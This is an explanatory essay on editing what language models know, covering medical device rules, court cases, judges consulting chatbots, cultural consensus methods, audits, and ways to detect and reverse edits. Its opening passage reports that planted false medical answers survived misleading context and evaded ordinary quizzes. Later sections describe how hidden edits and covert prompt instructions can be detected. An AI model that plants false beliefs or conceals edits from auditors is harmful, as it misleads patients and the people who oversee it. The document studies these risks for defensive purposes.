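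The false answers also usually persisted when Xu and colleagues added misleading context, irrelevant symptoms or appeals to a fake authority to some of the questions. In 16 of the 18 combinations of method and general-purpose model, the model still gave the planted answer more than 92% of the time. Some edits left more than 98% of answers to unrelated text questions unchanged, so an ordinary medical quiz might not reveal the tampering. Answers about unrelated images changed far more often, which would make the tampering easier to spot in a model that reads scans.

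People who add false claims to a model needn't be malicious. Someone who believes that a new mother must not eat fruit could write this into a shared model as medical advice. To an outsider, the result would look the same as an attack. A user could detect the error only by checking the claim against medical evidence, because the model's output would sound as confident as it does on anything else.

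### What device rules would catch

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The agency's current guidance on updating such software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance by submitting a plan with the original application. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

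Such plans don't cover every change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new submission. The plans are also voluntary, as the FDA noted in slides about an earlier version of the guidance.

A plan would probably catch a deliberate cultural change more easily than an accidental one. Suppose a company sells the hospital assistant as a device, with a plan that allows monthly updates to its knowledge of cancer drugs. Deliberately changing what the assistant tells families about disclosure would fall outside the plan, and the company would have to consider a new submission. But if a drug update happened to shift the disclosure answers, the assistant could still pass the plan's tests, which consist of 500 questions about drugs. The company would then miss the shift without having broken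 any rule.

The FDA's review standard also poses a difficulty. The review is meant to ensure that a device remains safe and effective, and a device might pass whether it answers "tell the patient" or "ask the family first." Either answer could count as a safety problem only if the reviewer regarded unwanted disclosure or unwanted secrecy as a harm.

Rules for generative AI are still being developed. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed approach as rating risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An answer to the daughter's question would presumably rate low on independence, because the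 doctor still decides what to say. Its seriousness rating would depend on whether the FDA counts a breach of the patient's wishes as a harm.

The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI companies, also wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. This is a reasonable reading of the agency's powers, but it exposes a large gap, since a worried daughter is at least as likely to ask an ordinary chatbot as a hospital's assistant. If the chatbot isn't a device, its developer can edit the answer without a change control plan.

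This may change soon. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued its own guidance on these plans to make national rules more alike. Shared rules could let a manufacturer use much the same plan in the United States and England, but the manufacturer would still have to set the model's recommended starting age for women's screening at 40 or 50.

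## Edits that touch law

Many legal questions, such as what the drinking age is or whether drivers may tint their car windows, have one right answer in each jurisdiction. An engineer can look up that answer and specify the jurisdiction where it applies, without having to decide whose view to write into the model.

Even when a question names the place, its answer can depend on common sense because the law itself relies on it, mainly in two ways. Courts apply standards such as the "reasonable person", which compare what someone did or believed with what a sensible member of the community would have done or believed. Judges also often give a statute or contract its ordinary meaning, reading it as an ordinary speaker of the language would. An edit can change a model's answers to either kind of question without contradicting any statute.

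### A car chase on video

In March 2001, police in Georgia clocked Victor Harris driving 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. When they signalled him to stop, he sped off. The chase lasted about six minutes and covered nearly ten miles, at speeds above 85 miles per hour, until Deputy Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car from behind. The crash left Harris paralysed. He sued Scott for using excessive force, in breach of the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures.

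Scott asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a court may grant only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Two lower courts refused. The appeals court accepted Harris's account, as courts normally do at this stage. In that account, the roads were mostly empty, and he kept control of the car and slowed down for turns. But police had also recorded the chase on video. In the opinion reprinted in Justia's *Scott v. Harris* (2007), Justice Antonin Scalia compares the video to a Hollywood car chase and concludes that "no reasonable jury could have believed" Harris.

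Eight of the nine justices agreed, but Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same video and thought it supported the lower courts. The majority put the video on the Court's website instead of arguing with him, and wrote that they were happy to let it "speak for itself".

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) tested this in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* by showing the video to about 1,350 American adults. Participants first read the facts that both sides accepted, then watched the video as if they were jurors and rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

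About three-quarters agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming his car, so a clear majority shared the Court's view. But on the consensus measure that Whiting and Watts use for common sense, a 75 to 25 split scores only 0.5, halfway between an even split and full agreement. Viewers were more divided over whether the police should have chased Harris at all, and 45% thought the chase wasn't worth the danger to the public. The average ratings also differed between groups.

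| Group | "Harris put the public at great risk of death" | "The danger justified ramming his car" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.42 | 3.51 |
| White | 5.03 | 4.55 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 4.07 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 4.82 |
| University degree | 4.89 | 4.10 |
| High school or less | 5.02 | 4.61 |

(The statements are shortened.) These groups disagreed more about what the danger justified than about how dangerous Harris's driving was. Viewers over 53 thought the driving about as dangerous as those under 37 did, although Stevens had suggested that his colleagues were alarmed because they were too young to have learned to drive on two-lane roads.

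Kahan and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict the views of people who combine several of these characteristics. Among wealthy, conservative white men from the western United States, more than 80% would find the ramming justified. Among liberal Black women from the Northeast with modest incomes and strongly egalitarian views, 65% would not.

Those profiles are deliberately extreme. Together, the characteristics in the model explained only about a tenth of the variation in answers about the ramming, so a person's race, politics and income are a poor guide to what that person will think. Only 6% of the sample, or about 80 people, were African American. Unlike a jury, the viewers never discussed the case with one another, and Kahan and colleagues say their results don't predict how a trial would have ended.

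Still, the dissenters were too numerous, and had too much in common, for the Court to dismiss them as unreasonable. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (2016) supports this with a later experiment, in which mock jurors' existing attitudes to the police influenced what they saw in real footage. Video was not conclusively better than other testimony at reducing this effect.

### One verdict for everyone

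The legal scholar Orin Kerr thought that the justices should simply believe their own eyes. He has a point, since a court has to decide the case and most Americans saw what the justices saw. Kahan and colleagues accept that the result may be defensible. The Court could have justified it by saying, for instance, that letting juries decide such cases would produce inconsistent verdicts, or that elected legislatures should set the rules for police chases. They object that the Court instead told a recognisable part of the public that no reasonable person could hold their view.

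An engineer who edits a model's answer about what is reasonable can do the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose a legal advice service edits its model to answer "yes" when asked whether the police can reasonably ram a fleeing car. That roughly matches what the US Supreme Court decided. But the Court's rule covers dangerous high-speed chases that threaten bystanders, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result, thought each case still needed its own assessment. If the edit carries over to similar questions, the model might also answer "yes" about a slow chase through an empty car park, and someone with a good claim could give up on it. The answer might also reach a user in Manila, where the Fourth Amendment has no force.

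The model can give each region its own answer about gifts for new parents, but it can't do this for a verdict, because a court can't find the same act lawful for Republicans and unlawful for Democrats. A better target answer would state the rule, list the facts that matter (speed, traffic, what the driver had done) and warn that jurors may disagree about them. A lawyer deciding whether to settle would want the same information.

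American law handles such disagreement by having people from different backgrounds argue until they reach a verdict. Kahan and colleagues quote a Michigan court that in 1862 called jurors "much better qualified" than judges to assess how provocation affects ordinary people, because jurors came from various classes and occupations. An edit replaces this argument with one person's answer before anybody has heard the facts.

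### What people in different countries believe about law

The chase divided viewers within one country, but some ideas about law are very similar across countries. In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,054 people in 11 countries, including Brazil, Cambodia, Germany, India and Poland. They asked about eight principles that the American philosopher Lon Fuller considered necessary for a legal system. These include making rules public, making them understandable to most people, and not punishing acts that were legal at the time.

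Half the participants judged whether any laws break these principles, and the other half judged whether any could. The estimated probability of siding with a principle was 54% in the first group and 81% in the second. People were therefore more likely to say that a secret or retroactive law couldn't exist than that none did, which is logically odd because anything that exists must be possible. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that people's idea of what law essentially is depends only weakly on the laws they know.

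The pattern appeared in all 11 countries, for all eight principles, and among lawyers as well as other people, but its strength varied widely. Asking about possible rather than actual laws multiplied the odds of siding with a principle by less than 1.6 in India and the United Kingdom, but by more than 7.5 in Brazil and Poland. Some of that variation may come from the samples, since the researchers used paid panels in some countries and recruited students or people found by word of mouth in others.

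This is good evidence for a shared core that an engineer could use. Most people in all these countries would think a model was wrong if it treated secret laws as a normal part of a legal system. But an edit would have to treat "Could a law be secret?" and "Are any laws secret?" as separate questions. People answer them differently, so an editing method that treats one as a rewording of the other would get one of them wrong.

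People also share a tendency to follow a rule's wording. Suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance drives in to reach an injured child. The ambulance breaks the letter of the rule but not its spirit. A second paper by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), found that this tendency to go by the letter was widespread across 15 sites. Its strength "varied markedly" because people's moral views of the act influenced their judgement more in some places than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral views aside.

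The paper also offers an explanation for the wording's appeal. When pairs of players had to reach the same interpretation without talking, they kept more closely to the literal meaning. Hannikainen and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree on its words. A model's answer about the ambulance would therefore suit people in some countries better than others even if everybody agreed on what "vehicle" means, which they don't entirely.

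### Asking a chatbot what a word means

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), an American appeals court considered whether installing a trampoline was landscaping. James Snell, a landscaper, had set one into the ground in a client's garden, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. A girl fell from it and hurt herself, the owner sued, and Snell's insurer refused to pay because it did not regard the work as landscaping. The judges didn't need to settle the word's meaning because Snell had said in the insurance application that the business did not build recreational or playground equipment (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

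Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion about language models, reprinted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024). He proposed only that people who interpret legal texts should "consider—consider" whether models might help them find a word's ordinary meaning. The idea has some appeal, since models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, while dictionaries contain what a few editors chose to include. According to the Australian Taxation Office's summary of the case, Newsom saw the answers as possible "additional datapoints" and did not expect them to lead to robot judges.

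Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*, which depended on the meaning of "physically restrained". The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* reports that Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini about the phrase ten times. The answers consistently described force applied through direct contact or a device, which matched the result of the usual dictionary method.

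In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and other things are vehicles, and compared its answers with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. They ran each prompt 100 times because they consider a spread of replies more useful than a single "best" one. This is an improvement because a spread can show that a bus is a much clearer case of a vehicle than a skateboard. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the spread of a model's answers need not match the spread of opinion among people.

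*Prompting from the bench* (2025) made a similar comparison using legal interpretation questions that people had already answered. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's answers, a correlation the paper describes as too weak for decisions about criminal law and civil rights. Newer models may do better, but the tests of everyday norms give little reason to assume they would capture disagreement between groups.

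Other critics object in principle. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises having a model interpret the law instead of a judge, a practice that goes further than Newsom's proposal. Scher (2026) argues that relying on a model may break the rules against *ex parte* communication, meaning contact about a case without the parties present. Consulting a chatbot differs from the private dictionary lookups judges have always made, because both sides can open the same edition of a dictionary, while a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and the version of the model running that day.

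It is unclear how far the practice will spread. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer still wrote only that AI-generated definitions "may influence" how courts read insurance policies and other contracts.

### If somebody had edited the model

Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object mainly that private interests shape the models. An edit would let such an interest change the meaning a model gives a single word.

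Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time when asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. A company then edits its copy to answer "no" 95% of the time, perhaps because customers of its gardening service found the old answers confusing. A judge later asks the edited copy the question ten times. The chance of getting at least nine "no" answers is 91%, whereas before the edit the chance of at least nine answers agreeing either way was about 5%. The edit makes the word's uncertain meaning look settled, and asking more times strengthens that impression.

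Asking models from several companies, as Newsom did, gives some protection, because an edit to one model would probably make its answer differ from the others. A court that uses one research tool built on one model has less protection. The parties couldn't easily challenge the answer unless the judge disclosed the prompts and the exact model version.

The edit may also be correct for the people who asked for it. In Britain, "pavement" means the path beside a road, while Americans generally use it for the road surface. An engineer in London might edit a model to give the British meaning, and British users would rightly welcome the change. If the same copy then helped an American court interpret an ordinance about vehicles parked on the pavement, it could lead the court to rule a lawful act unlawful. A conditional edit would have to distinguish British from American usage, and it couldn't rely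 on the document's language because both are English.

### Updating what a model knows about law

Little has been published on editing models' legal knowledge. *LeKUBE* (2024) is a benchmark for legal updates, which matter because legislatures keep changing the law. When a statute changes, testers can at least check a model's answers against the new text.

*AUTOLAW* (2025) comes closer to questions of judgement because it uses scenarios. For each edit, it combines a prompt, a scenario x and the expected answer y, and applies the change with EasyEdit. Each scenario can have only one expected answer. If x described the Harris chase, somebody would have to choose "reasonable" or "unreasonable" as y, and the method would count the other answer as a failure.

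AUTOLAW also has several models vote, like a jury. In one run, six models voted on 630 examples. Voting can cancel out random mistakes, but it doesn't reproduce a jury's mix of backgrounds if the models share similar defaults, as the four tested on everyday norms did. Even a unanimous vote could then represent a narrow range of views.

Neither project appears to test whether an edit about a standard works equally well for different communities. That test would need scenarios on which people are known to disagree, and the spread of their answers. Kahan and colleagues' data could supply one such scenario.

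### The EU's rules for courts

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This covers questions of reasonableness and ordinary meaning. The duties of companies that supply such systems will include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and allowing for human oversight.

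These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the package moved the start date for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company can edit the model behind a court's research assistant without having to meet the high-risk requirements.

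Even after that date, whether a system belongs on the list may depend largely on what its supplier intended it for. A research assistant sold to courts clearly belongs there. A general chatbot that a judge uses to look up "landscaping" may well not, much as a general chatbot can fall outside the American rules for medical devices. Newsom used general chatbots in his experiments.

The amendments may make it easier to check an edited system for unequal treatment. A company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether a court assistant serves ethnic groups equally well, but European privacy law restricts such data. Orrick notes that the package extends the legal basis for some data processing meant to detect bias. But such a check usually compares how the system treats the people it is asked about, so it could miss an assistant that recommends the same outcome for Black and white drivers in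 identical chases but tells every judge that only one view of the chase is reasonable.

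## Expert review and audits of edited models

Expert review before an edit, or an audit after it, could catch a change that suits users in Manila but misleads users in Tbilisi. For that to happen, the right people must check the right statements and report the results separately for each group.

### Two annotators and 200 outputs

Zhang and colleagues describe one of the few human checks of commonsense edits. They gave two annotators 200 outputs from models edited with CONKE, all of which had passed the plausibility verifier VERA. The annotators were unpaid graduate students with research experience in language processing and commonsense reasoning. They were somewhat more generous than VERA but ranked the editing methods similarly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VERA is good enough to find the errors that need editing.

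The check shows only how often two annotators accept a statement that VERA has already accepted. They didn't judge the statements VERA had rejected, so the check can't show how many of those were reasonable.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 statements. VERA passes 700, of which 665 are acceptable, and rejects 300, of which 120 are acceptable. Annotators who see only the passed statements would find 95% of them acceptable, but would not see that 40% of the statements marked for correction needed none. The statement about the Romanian custom of bringing a gift on a visit, which scored 0.42 in the earlier hypothetical case, would be among those 120.

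The 200 statements also came from the edited models' output, not from the roughly 160,000 pieces of knowledge used to edit them. A model can give a sensible answer about a new event even if some of the answers it was edited to give are wrong, so a reviewer has to sample the edits themselves to find out whether they are right.

### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers draw 200 of the 160,000 statements at random and find no faults, as many as about 2,400 of the statements could still be faulty. When a share p of all the statements is faulty, the chance of drawing 200 good ones is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n items without a fault, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower the limit to 100 faulty statements, the reviewers would have to check about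 4,800 statements and find no faults.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 3%, or 4,800 statements. A second reviewer helps only if they catch mistakes the first one missed, and two people who know little about Romania will probably miss the same ones.

A random sample is especially weak for small groups. Suppose 2% of the statements, or 3,200, concern customs in one particular country. A sample of 200 will contain about four of them. Even if all four are correct, up to 53% of that country's statements could be wrong. The reviewers can solve this by drawing a separate sample for each country, but 200 statements for each of 20 countries is 4,000 in total, and they need people from all 20 countries to judge them.

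Zhang and colleagues compare acceptance rates between editing methods but don't break them down by country or culture, so their check doesn't test whether human review prevents cultural harm.

### Choosing the experts

An oncologist is the right person to check a claim about cancer drugs, and a lawyer can check one about the drinking age, but the experts on a custom or norm are the people who live with it. The CONKE annotators knew the technology well, which helps in spotting garbled or illogical output, but knowing how language models work doesn't qualify someone to judge a claim about what visitors bring in Bucharest.

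Some questions need both medical and local expertise. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* examines what people in one community believe about bleeding after childbirth. To test whether they shared a view, the researchers analysed the answers of 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants to 234 questions. They left out skilled birth attendants, whose professional training might have given them different beliefs. An engineer who edits a model's advice for new mothers in Matlab needs a doctor to say how much bleeding is dangerous. But only local women can say what their neighbours would see as a warning sign, and advice that ignores this may not persuade anyone to go to a hospital.

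Asking a few members of the group isn't enough either, because they may disagree with one another or agree on something that most of the group would reject. Borah and colleagues found that foreigners can agree with one another even more readily than members do. This may be because they know less. The reviewer needs a way to tell whether the group has a shared answer.

### Testing whether a group shares an answer

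Anthropologists have long had this problem. A visitor who asks villagers about their customs doesn't know the right answers or which villagers are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among the answers. Their idea, known as cultural consensus theory, is that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who don't. Tennis players, for instance, give more similar answers about the rules of tennis than people who have never played.

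The theory makes three assumptions:

1. The same set of right answers applies to everybody in the sample.
2. People answer independently of one another.
3. Each person is equally knowledgeable about every question, so no question is harder than the rest.

Let Dᵢ, the competence of person i, be the probability that they know the group's answer to a question. When they don't know, they pick one of L options at random. Their chance of giving the group's answer is therefore

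Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ) ÷ L.

Someone with a competence of 0.7 on a test with five options should get 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 5 = 76% right. Two people i and j always match when both know the answer, and otherwise match by luck. The share of questions on which they match is

mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L.

The researcher can observe mᵢⱼ without knowing any right answers and calculate the competences from it. Suppose three women in Chennai, A, B and C, answer a set of questions about gifts, each with two options. A matches B on 72.5% of the questions and C on 72.5%, while B and C match on 62.5%. With two options, DᵢDⱼ = 2mᵢⱼ − 1, so the product of competences is 0.45 for A and B, 0.45 for A and C, and 0.25 for B and C. The only solution is a competence of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for each of the others.

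These numbers help settle individual questions. A gives the group's answer 95% of the time, and B and C each give it 75% of the time. Suppose A says that the usual gift for new parents is bangles, and B and C say clothes. The probability of this pattern is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.059 if bangles are right and 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.028 if clothes are. Bangles are about twice as likely, although a simple vote would choose clothes.

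Before trusting such a result, the researcher has to check the first assumption, that the group has a shared model. The analysis breaks the table of agreement between people into patterns and gives each one an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement that pattern explains. By convention, researchers conclude that the group has a shared model if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applies this test to its whole sample and to urban and rural people separately, and also reports how well the model fits the observed agreement.

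*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* takes a lower ratio as a sign that the group has more than one right answer. Romney and colleagues also allow that culture may not define the subject at all, or that something else has gone wrong. Their more cautious reading is better for an engineer, because a badly worded questionnaire can make a group look divided when it isn't.

### No Palestinian answer

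The West Bank provides a good example of a group with no shared answer. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* (Schuster, Brewis and colleagues, 2019) analysed interviews with 392 Palestinians for a US-funded justice project. Each person judged 60 statements about women's empowerment and gender-based violence true or false.

The researchers found no single model shared by the whole sample. Women had a shared model, and so did some smaller groups, such as people living in villages. Men had no shared model, even when the researchers divided them into subgroups. If an engineer had asked two men in Ramallah for "the Palestinian view," their answer would have been a poor guide to what women thought and not much better for other men.

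Each interview took about 20 minutes for 60 questions, but the 392 interviews add up to roughly 130 hours, and much of the work came before them. The team collected 121 possible statements from earlier research, project documents and meetings with local experts, then cut and reworded them over several rounds, including 44 pilot interviews. The team recruited participants in streets and shops, which may have left out women who seldom go out.

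A reviewer needs fewer people when those people know the subject well and agree with each other. Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four people on familiar subjects. Schuster and colleagues give a minimum of 20 people per group and 20 questions per subject, assuming moderate agreement. The INDICA study's five respondents per Indian region would be enough only in the most favourable case. A reviewer also can't run the analysis on a single edit, so checking the answer about gifts for new parents would mean writing at least 19 other questions on the same subject.

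The 3:1 test can miss a minority culture. In a sample of 100 people who all know their own customs equally well, 80 might belong to one community and 20 to another whose answers match those of the first only by chance. The two largest eigenvalues would then have a ratio of about 80 to 20, or 4:1, so the sample would pass as one culture. The analysis would give the 20 a competence near zero, as if they were ignorant, and give their answers almost no weight. An analyst can still find them by checking individual scores and the pattern associated with the second eigenvalue, as Schuster and colleagues did when they searched for subgroups.

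Newer versions of the method relax some of its assumptions. *Social learning is critical to breastfeeding success*, a study of pastoralists in rural Namibia, uses one that allows some questions to be harder than others and handles missing answers. No version measures whether a shared belief is a good one. In the West Bank, reporting abuse by a relative breaks a social norm. If everybody knew that norm, it would pass the test easily, but a model that advised victims to stay silent would still be giving terrible advice.

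No published study appears to have used cultural consensus analysis to approve or reject an edit. The method is well suited to customs, though, because it can show that a group has no single view, which is what reviewers most need to know and rarely ask about.

### Asking the public

AI companies have asked larger numbers of people how a model should behave. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, using an online platform that groups participants with similar opinions. The researchers wrote the principles with broad support across those groups into a constitution and trained a model on it. In August 2025, OpenAI published a similar exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers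 to contested questions. OpenAI compared the rankings with its written rules for its models and changed some of the rules.

Both exercises give people outside the company some influence, which neither CONKE's pipeline nor its two annotators did. Participants say how they want a model to behave, whereas informants in cultural consensus analysis report what their community takes for granted. The exercises are more useful for deciding whether a model should mention regional differences, while cultural consensus analysis is more useful for finding out what people in Chennai give.

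Choosing principles that every opinion group supports is a reasonable way to write one set of rules for everybody, but it removes the statements on which groups disagree. Reviewers of cultural commonsense edits most need to see those statements. A shared principle, such as that the model should be balanced, doesn't settle which dinner or gift to suggest.

The most serious objection is that a thousand Americans can't represent Georgians. Including more countries helps, but 1,000 people spread evenly over 20 countries is only 50 per country, and people who join online studies are rarely typical of their country.

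Consulting 1,000 members of the public for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours of their time. That is reasonable for a set of principles that a company revises once a year, but far too much for a single edit, which takes a few seconds. A company could reasonably ask the public to set the rules for when an edit needs local review, and leave the individual answers to people from the groups concerned.

Collective Constitutional AI tested for harm using a benchmark of social stereotypes, on which the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that public input protects people in other countries from a bad edit, because the benchmark reflects American stereotypes and training on principles differs from editing one answer.

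### What an audit should cover

Somebody has to test the edited model to find out how an edit affects other answers, because review before the edit can't reveal this. Zhang and colleagues propose regular audits but don't say what an audit should contain or report results from any. The evidence on how edits spread suggests that an audit should have at least five parts, shown here for an edit that makes "bangles" the answer to a question about gifts for new parents.

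| Part of the audit | With the gift edit | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Split every result by group | Report the share of fitting answers for each Indian region | One region loses although the average rises |
| Ask with and without a named culture | "What should I give new parents?" and then the same question "in Kolkata" | The edit changed the default answer, or overrides a place the user named |
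| Use every language the product supports | Ask in English, Hindi, Tamil and Bengali | The edit reaches people it wasn't meant for, or misses those it was |
| Repeat the test after further edits | Ask the same questions again after each new batch | Later edits have damaged earlier answers |
| Keep a log | Record the target answer, the intended region, the evidence and who approved it | Nobody from the region had a say |

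The right answers for the test should come from members of each group, not from the unedited model as in locality scores.

Splitting the results is the most important part of an audit. Suppose the company in Manila tests its rice edit with 1,000 questions about meals, allocated in proportion to where its users live.

| Users | Questions | Fitting answers before | Fitting answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
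| Philippines | 700 | 80% | 88% |
| United States | 200 | 80% | 80% |
| Georgia | 100 | 80% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 81.6% |

The overall score rises by 1.6 points while the share of fitting answers for Georgians falls by half. The smaller a group is, the less its losses affect the average.

Each group also needs enough questions. With 100 questions and a true score of 80%, chance alone can move the result by up to about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the Georgians' loss, but to detect a fall of 5 points the company would need about 400 questions or more. At 400 per group, an audit of 20 groups would need 8,000 questions, or 16,000 if the company asks each one both with and without naming a culture.

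Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to have gained or lost, assuming the tests are independent. The auditor should therefore retest a worrying result with new questions before anybody reverses an edit because of it.

### How the scoring can mislead an auditor

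Two auditors can disagree about the same edited model because they score its answers differently. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* compares MEMIT with three other editing methods on the same false facts, using the older model GPT-J. MEMIT came first, with 86.6%, when the test was whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It came last, with 31.2%, when the test was whether each piece of the new answer was the model's top choice. It came third, with 46.2%, when the researchers let the model write freely and searched the text for the new answer.

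The third approach is closest to what users see, but searching for a word produces false matches. When asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model said that he worked in the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The test counted this answer as correct because it contained the target word, "Rome". A cultural audit that searches for "bangles" could make the same mistake with "Never give bangles", or with an answer that recommends clothes for Chennai and mentions bangles as a custom elsewhere. The researchers checked 200 answers by hand, and an auditor should do the same with a sample from each group.

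The auditor should also score the unedited model. On one of the four datasets, the unedited GPT-J scored higher than any edited version when scoring was done by searching free text. Without that comparison, the edits would have looked moderately successful.

An audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. Many customers reach a model through a reseller and can't see whether it has been replaced. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheap way to check. The method asks questions at the edge of what a model knows, where its stable answers, including its stable mistakes, work like a fingerprint. It detected all 155 model substitutions that the researchers considered economically relevant, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In the field, 7 of 28 services didn't match the model they were supposed to offer. Once a reference is on file, a check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

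A hospital could use fingerprint questions to confirm that its supplier still runs the audited model. The hospital would probably miss a single edit, because changing one answer about dinner or a diagnosis would leave the answers to nearly all the fingerprint questions unchanged.

I have found no audit of this kind for an edited commonsense model, and no study of whether users in smaller groups fare better with audited models than with unaudited ones.

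### Finding an edit without a log

A developer with a log of edits and a copy of the original weights can immediately see what has changed. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger has neither, so researchers have looked for traces that an edit leaves.

Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT leave a trace by making the model overconfident in the target answer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses this overconfidence to train a simple classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited. With GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the classifier's F1 score ranged from 90.7 to 98.0 for ROME and from 74.2 to 88.7 for MEMIT, but was as low as 53.6 for MEND. Guessing would score about 50. The classifier needs the model's internal states or its output probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. The tester must also know which editing method to look for and have a list of facts to check.

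Edits hidden in a prompt also leave traces, and *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a classifier that looks for them using only the probabilities of the ten most likely next words. This could help a customer whose supplier adds hidden instructions, provided the supplier shares those probabilities.

Edits that stop as soon as the target becomes the most likely answer are fairer to other groups but may be harder to find, because they produce less overconfidence. None of these studies tests such edits.

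Detecting that an answer was edited doesn't show whether the edit harms anyone. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish harmful edits from ordinary factual updates. Their harmful categories are misinformation, offensive content, misleading advice about behaviour, and bias. They report an average F1 score of 0.745 over 92 trials and consider the remaining errors a significant risk. The rice edit fits none of the harmful categories and is true for the people who asked for it, so even a perfect classifier would most likely label it a factual update.

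In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover the inserted answer directly from the edited weights, without a list of suspicious facts. For edits made with ROME, this worked 99% of the time on GPT2-XL and 91% on Qwen2.5. An auditor in Tbilisi could in principle learn that somebody had written "rice" into a downloaded model, though not immediately which question it was meant to answer.

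### Undoing an edit

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to remove an edit without knowing what it was. Any weight matrix M can be written as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is a number that gives the size of a term, and each u and v is a vector. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, and because this matrix favors the new answer so strongly, the edit tends to show up in the first few terms. Removing 11 to 15 of these terms restored the original answer in about 94% of cases on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5, which still gave the inserted answer for about a quarter of the edited facts.

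Removing the large terms undoes good edits along with bad ones. If the model contained both the rice edit and a correction to a drug dose, the auditor would lose the correction too. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for undoing only chosen edits. The method keeps the large terms but multiplies each entry of their vectors by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers the chosen questions much as it would with the large terms removed. A penalty discourages changes elsewhere in the sentence.

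The method needs the edited weights and a list of the facts to reverse, but not the original model or a full history of its edits. Anyone who can reach the model only through a company's service therefore can't use it. The table shows the results of reversing 50 edits at once in Llama-3-8B, tested with reworded questions about false facts. A fact counts as restored if the next word matches the original model's.

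| Editing method | Edits in the model | Chosen facts matching the original, before reversal (%) | After reversal (%) | Other edits kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
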